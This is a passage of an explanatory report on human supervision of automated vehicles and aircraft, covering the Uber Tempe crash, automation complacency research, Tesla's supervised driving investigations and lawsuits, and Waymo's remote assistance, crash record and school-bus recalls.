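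The flydubai attack in September 2026 makes the security requirement harder to meet. The security scenario in Zon and Roelen's assessment covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a pilot who wants to crash. Under the cruise proposal, such a pilot would be alone for two hours while the colleague who might stop them slept, possibly on the other side of a locked door.

Research continues all the same. According to the EU's research website CORDIS, an EU-funded project called RESPONSE is working on automation that could take over if a single pilot became incapacitated. Airbus has tested parts of such a system. In the ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, an A350 used a learned image-recognition system to take off and land automatically. DragonFly, which Airbus tested on an A350 in 2023, could choose an airport, fly there and land if the crew became incapacitated, much as Garmin Autoland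 does for small aircraft. It also gave pilots warnings and guidance while taxiing. Both were demonstrations, and any learned system would have to satisfy certification rules that regulators are still developing.

Embraer has gone further with a narrower task and obtained approval for an automatic take-off system on its E2 regional jets. Pilots normally pull back on the controls to lift the nose, and their technique varies. The system raises the nose at the right speed and to the right angle each time, so the aircraft can carry more weight from a short runway. Two pilots still monitor the take-off and can abandon it if something goes wrong. An airline can therefore benefit without giving up a pilot, and regulators can see how the system performs while two people are there to correct it.

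## The Uber crash in Tempe: people paid to watch a machine drive

In autumn 2017 Uber's driverless-car division cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

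The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. It was dark, but the road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

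### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. This kind of classifier is usually trained on data, but Uber's engineers chose the rules for what the car did with the results.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
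|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane. |
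| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. A one-second delay begins. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

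The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, it repeatedly lost the record of her movement. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they often saw people do this.

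Uber built in the delay deliberately because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

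Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from her. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Full braking could therefore just have stopped the car in time if the brakes had responded instantly. But under Uber's limits, the software would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. The car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

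The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British car safety organisation, repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

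### The software, the operator and the company

Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path and did not brake. Uber employed people to watch the software because an unfinished system can be expected to fail in these ways.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another phone, but in either case she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin an effective response.

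Uber had set the conditions of Vasquez's job. After a new tablet made it easier to log unusual events, the company removed the second operator from each car so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and use the tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. When they did, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

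The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which she may have made because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

Uber's later changes suggest that the company bore a large share of the responsibility, since it could have made many of them before the crash. It brought back the second operator, installed cameras that raised an alarm when the driver looked away for several seconds, left Volvo's braking system on and ended the one-second delay. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from six months after the crash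 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Some researchers blame pilots' automation surprises on automation complacency, which means poor checking of an automatic system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this complacency affects performance. They had 24 volunteers, none of them pilots, fly a simple computer simulation in four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed.

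For some volunteers the system always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for others it alternated between these rates every ten minutes. People with the changeable system caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people with the constant one. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people only had to watch the gauges, and they were very good at catching the faults the system missed, however reliable it was.

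Competition from other tasks was therefore part of the problem. A steady machine gives people a reason to turn their attention to other things, and they do so when they have a full set of tasks. These volunteers were novices watching harmless gauges, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of the research that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

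Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever rarely changes. In their view, a person is complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires. This is a fair criticism of many laboratory studies, but it hardly excuses what happened in Tempe. Watching a television show was not part of the operator's job, and the best strategy on a city street is to watch the road almost continuously, because a hazard can develop within seconds.

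However, an earlier experience could have misled Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its software was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. An operator who sees this may come to expect a warning whenever they need to take over. But in an emergency, Uber had set the alarm to go off only after the delay.

### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, which they call calibration. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to give up its benefits.

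They add that trust should also have good resolution, meaning that it changes when the machine's ability changes, and should be specific to particular functions and situations. Uber's car could follow its lane and stop at traffic lights but could not predict the path of someone crossing between junctions. An operator with a single overall level of trust would have relied on the car too much when someone crossed there.

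Experience is a poor way to learn about rare failures. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. If a situation as dangerous as the one with Herzberg arises once in 50,000 trips, the chance of never meeting it in 73 trips is

(1 − 1/50,000)⁷³ ≈ 99.85%.

One crash cannot establish the true rate, but with any rate this low, an operator can look away hundreds of times without consequence, and each time the habit seems a little safer. Uber was in a better position than the operator to know the car's weaknesses, because it had designed the software and had data from the whole fleet.

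This can also cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in a million trips and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, causing ten accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to ten, but the supervisor has stopped paying attention and misses nine of them. The machine is ten times as reliable, but accidents have fallen only from ten to nine. These figures are invented, and a supervisor's attention may decline less, but a company can't assume that a better machine needs less supervision until it can operate safely without any.

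### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. They differ mainly in what the person still has to do.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and corrects mistakes |
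| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Levels 2 and 3 depend on a handover from the car to the driver. At level 2 the car may give no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem as well as fix it. At level 3 the car has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for someone who has been reading or watching a film to take over. Cars with nobody at the wheel, such as Waymo's, operate at level 4 and avoid this kind of handover. Uber was trying to build such a car, but during testing Vasquez's duties were essentially those of a level 2 driver.

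The levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, and a higher number does not mean a safer car. They have little to do with the names companies use in advertising. The NTSB noted that names such as Tesla's "Autopilot" and Nissan's "ProPilot" can add to public confusion about what cars can do.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

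Comparisons within the same experiments show what made the difference:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having other traffic around | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Getting a warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
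| Getting a sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, probably because they used it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. A slow takeover can therefore be careful, and a fast one may involve dangerous braking or steering. Age had no consistent effect. Another review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that heavier traffic shortened takeover times, so the effect of traffic is uncertain.

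The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. A driver who noticed Herzberg then and took the average 2.7 seconds to start braking would have had 1.2 seconds left, barely enough to stop.

Drivers on real roads may well be slower. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, often with several takeovers in one session, and the averages left out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. They recommend better sensors, to give drivers more time, and a ban on handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

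### Tesla's supervised driving systems

Uber's operators were employees with three weeks of training. Tesla has given a similar job to millions of its customers. Its older system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and away from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights, and recent versions are largely a learned system. Both are level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road all the time.

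In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. The following April NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash.

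NHTSA has since begun investigating Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step required before it can seek a recall.

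Another inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes with FSD on. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reported that the number of incidents later rose to at least 80. NHTSA is also examining how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek.

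These counts cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out how far people drove with it and how often it prevented a crash. Tesla says that FSD is much safer. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the company's statistics misleading in a letter to NHTSA and argued that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. Drivers who believe an inflated safety figure will trust FSD too much before they first use it.

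### Does monitoring keep drivers attentive?

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive while a level 2 system is on in two main ways. Sensors in the steering wheel detect whether the driver is holding or turning it, and cameras inside the car track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and may eventually switch the system off.

Drivers adapt to these warnings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, lent a Tesla to 14 people for a month each. It reported in 2024 that they set off 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, and usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, warnings escalated 64% less often because the drivers had learned how to satisfy the system, but they went on doing other things between warnings. The institute also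 rated the safeguards on 14 such systems that year, and classed 11 as poor and only one as acceptable.

Cameras that check where a driver is looking are harder to fool than steering-wheel sensors, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, suggests that they don't show whether the driver is ready to act. In the study, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, after which the car failed to avoid an object in its lane. Warnings had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some had expected the car to avoid it.

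Monitoring probably still prevents some crashes. An alarm for looking away would have sounded repeatedly in Vasquez's car, and it could have interrupted the roughly five seconds she spent looking down before the crash. But companies have a commercial reason to relax monitoring, since customers dislike the warnings. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had agreed to drop the steering-wheel warnings for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD. Research on complacency gives little support to this, because the drivers who know the system best have also had the most experience of nothing going wrong.

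### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can serve a similar purpose, taking the blame when the system fails despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, where public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

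The criminal case over Herzberg's death fits this description fairly well. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury weighed the company's decisions.

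But Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them, and Uber had forbidden her to use a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. Elish's argument is more convincing about how the blame was divided. Vasquez's mistake was fatal only because Uber had removed the other safeguards, and no court held the company criminally responsible for that. Prosecutors can more easily prove that one person looked away than that an organisation accepted too much risk.

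Civil courts have been more willing to divide responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

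Tesla blames the crash on the driver's negligence. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the award, but it does not clear Tesla of all blame, because a company can foresee that some drivers will rely too much on a system called Autopilot and can design the system to account for that.

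Other cases have ended before a jury could decide. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The terms are secret. The judge had earlier allowed the family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed and had called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family sued both the company and the driver, who said he had been using driver assistance (Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

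Companies do not always escape criminal law either. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a US charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Elish's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule about who is held responsible, but operators do face the risk she describes, especially in criminal cases. Probation for Vasquez may discourage other operators from using their phones, but it doesn't make supervisors look at the videos. Uber could have fixed that problem at little cost before the crash.

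## Waymo: cars with no driver and staff who help from a distance

A Waymo taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so no one aboard has to watch the road in case the software fails, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to do in Tempe. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

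The cars sense their surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras, and much of the software that drives them is learned from data. They are level 4 vehicles, which means they drive themselves only in certain conditions, including certain areas, types of road and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

Waymo chooses these conditions, but in California two state agencies must approve them. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand its service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

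### What remote staff can do

When the software is too uncertain about a scene to continue, the car can stop and send a question to a person in an office. This is called remote assistance, and the person advises the car but does not steer it continuously. They might confirm that a street is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff answer requests rather than monitor the cars, and that the software can accept or reject their advice while it continues to steer and brake.

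In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies and criticises this arrangement in its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local driving licence. Messages to or from them take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if the remote worker were steering. The delay matters much less when a stopped car is waiting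 for an answer, because the worker needs longer than that just to look at the pictures.

The report's criticism of secrecy is harder to answer, because all seven companies refused to say how often their staff help. Waymo's crash figures reflect the software and the staff together, so without that information outsiders cannot tell how well the software would do alone.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

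| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The size of the difference depends on the type of crash. For crashes with any injury, the figures are:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
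|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and in most of them the Waymo car is probably the one in front. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by an inattentive driver behind.

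### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Companies must tell the federal government about very minor contacts, but people often do not report crashes at all. A raw comparison would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. Waymo takes its human figures from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and then makes several adjustments:

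- It counts vehicles that crash, not crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles that everyone drove would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
- It raises the human rate of injury crashes because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of them.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy areas with more crashes.

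Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, used the same general method for the first 56.7 million miles.

### What independent researchers found

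The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them avoid estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes, even when they included the doubtful cases.

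Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

Results differed between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven too little there for that figure to be reliable.

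San Francisco is also where the choice of baseline matters most. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, suburbs included. The IIHS baseline is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drives, but the fivefold gap shows how much the reported reduction can depend on these adjustments. Even with the lower baseline, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about 76% below that of human drivers.

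Injury figures are harder to compare because a human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, while about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all driverless operators and found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the comparison as a whole. Empty cars probably exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat, but they cannot explain most of it.

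Another dispute is about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that it could also be compared with how well people are able to drive. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in some of its own tests, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is still the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it is too low a standard for deciding whether Waymo should have prevented a particular crash.

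Lower risk per mile can also lead to more miles. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. That seems unlikely for taxi trips that people would otherwise make by car. But a trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds traffic, and so does an empty car on its way to the next passenger.

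### How many miles would prove that the cars kill fewer people?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable one. A simple rule shows how far would be enough. If the chance of a fatal crash in each mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If the true rate is *p* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* miles with no fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

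In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied this rule to driverless cars. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven just under 275 million miles by the end of June 2026. Its total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it had added almost four million miles a week since then. At that rate, it must have passed 275 million in July.

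But the rule requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not have one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the rider, who died. Waymo's cars do not seem to have caused either death, but both deaths still count in this test because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one driver did nothing wrong.

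Each death raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's published figures imply about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, so the number of fatal crashes by June was probably two or three. If there were two and nobody else died, Waymo would reach 578 million miles with two fatal crashes around the end of 2027 at its present pace.

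However, the human figure in this calculation counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways, where people die less often per mile. Teoh and colleagues give a closer match. In Waymo's cities, away from freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Measured against that rate, Waymo would need only about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes to show that it has fewer per mile than human drivers. Its first 50 million miles without a fatal crash proved little, because average human drivers would have had only 1.1 over that distance, and about a one in three chance of having none.

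Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a clearer comparison. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where its benchmark predicts 58. Even the upper bound for three, 7.75, is 87% below the benchmark. It is reasonable to expect a car that causes so few serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too, but this is an inference.

The method doesn't work for aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because testing it would take three billion hours without a failure. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's fleet drives about ten million hours a year, so the test would last almost 300 years. Engineers who have to meet such a limit analyse the design and use backup systems that fail independently. Both are harder with a learned system, which has no complete list of rules to analyse.

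### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo changes its software regularly, and versions it no longer uses drove most of the 271.3 million miles. All these calculations nevertheless treat the miles as repeated trials of the same driver.

If a new version covers 24 million miles in six weeks without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is 3 ÷ 24 million, or 12.5 per 100 million miles. This is more than ten times the human rate of 1.09, so the version's own record gives almost no information about its risk of deaths. The record is more useful for injuries, because Waymo's usual rate would produce about 16 injury crashes over that distance and the company would probably notice if that number doubled.

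Waymo defends combining the miles driven by all versions of its software by arguing that researchers do the same for technologies such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. It tests each new version separately before release. Miles driven by older versions remain useful because a new version normally keeps most of what worked in the last one. But anyone who relies on those miles also relies on Waymo's own tests to catch whatever the update made worse.

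Waymo's first recall over cars that passed stopped school buses covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault into a fleet that already had a long and good record.

### The San Francisco power cut

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. If each of 3,000 drivers has a 1% chance of misjudging an unusual situation, about 30 will. If 3,000 cars run the same software and there is a 1% chance that it cannot handle the situation, the average number of failures is still 30, but either no car fails or all of them do.

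On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

The software was designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But in some cases the cars also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service. So many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

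A small staff can cope for months and then fail suddenly. In an invented example, 70 people who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can handle 140 a minute, which is plenty when cars need help at different times. If 700 cars ask at once, the last one waits five minutes, while new requests keep arriving. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. This should work for power cuts, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause a similar rush or cut the cars off from the staff.

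### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, and the following month NHTSA opened a federal inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Schools in Austin eventually counted 19 such cases. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

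Waymo's cars often stopped correctly for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software by 17 November and said the cars now did better than human drivers. Austin's schools reported five more cases that month and asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving or leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 cars, but it had already installed the update, so the recall mainly put the repair on record.

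On 12 January 2026 a Waymo again passed a school bus in Austin, and this time a person made the decisive mistake. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up students. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

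Companies had assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey rightly says that this case casts doubt on that claim. It also asks whether the employee had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but the employee was in Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely. A simpler explanation is that the employee glanced at a picture and misjudged it. The car had correctly stopped, and remote assistance made it less safe. A cautious design could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, since waiting does little harm.

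Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Nobody has published how many stopped buses human drivers and Waymo cars each met, so the two groups can't be compared fairly. But a ticket changes one driver's behaviour, while Waymo can correct every car at once. That should be a great advantage, but Waymo's first correction was not enough. The safety researcher Koopman made the same criticism of the recall in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

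Another car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has had no school bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). On 9 November NHTSA nevertheless opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the cases it knew of had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

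### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

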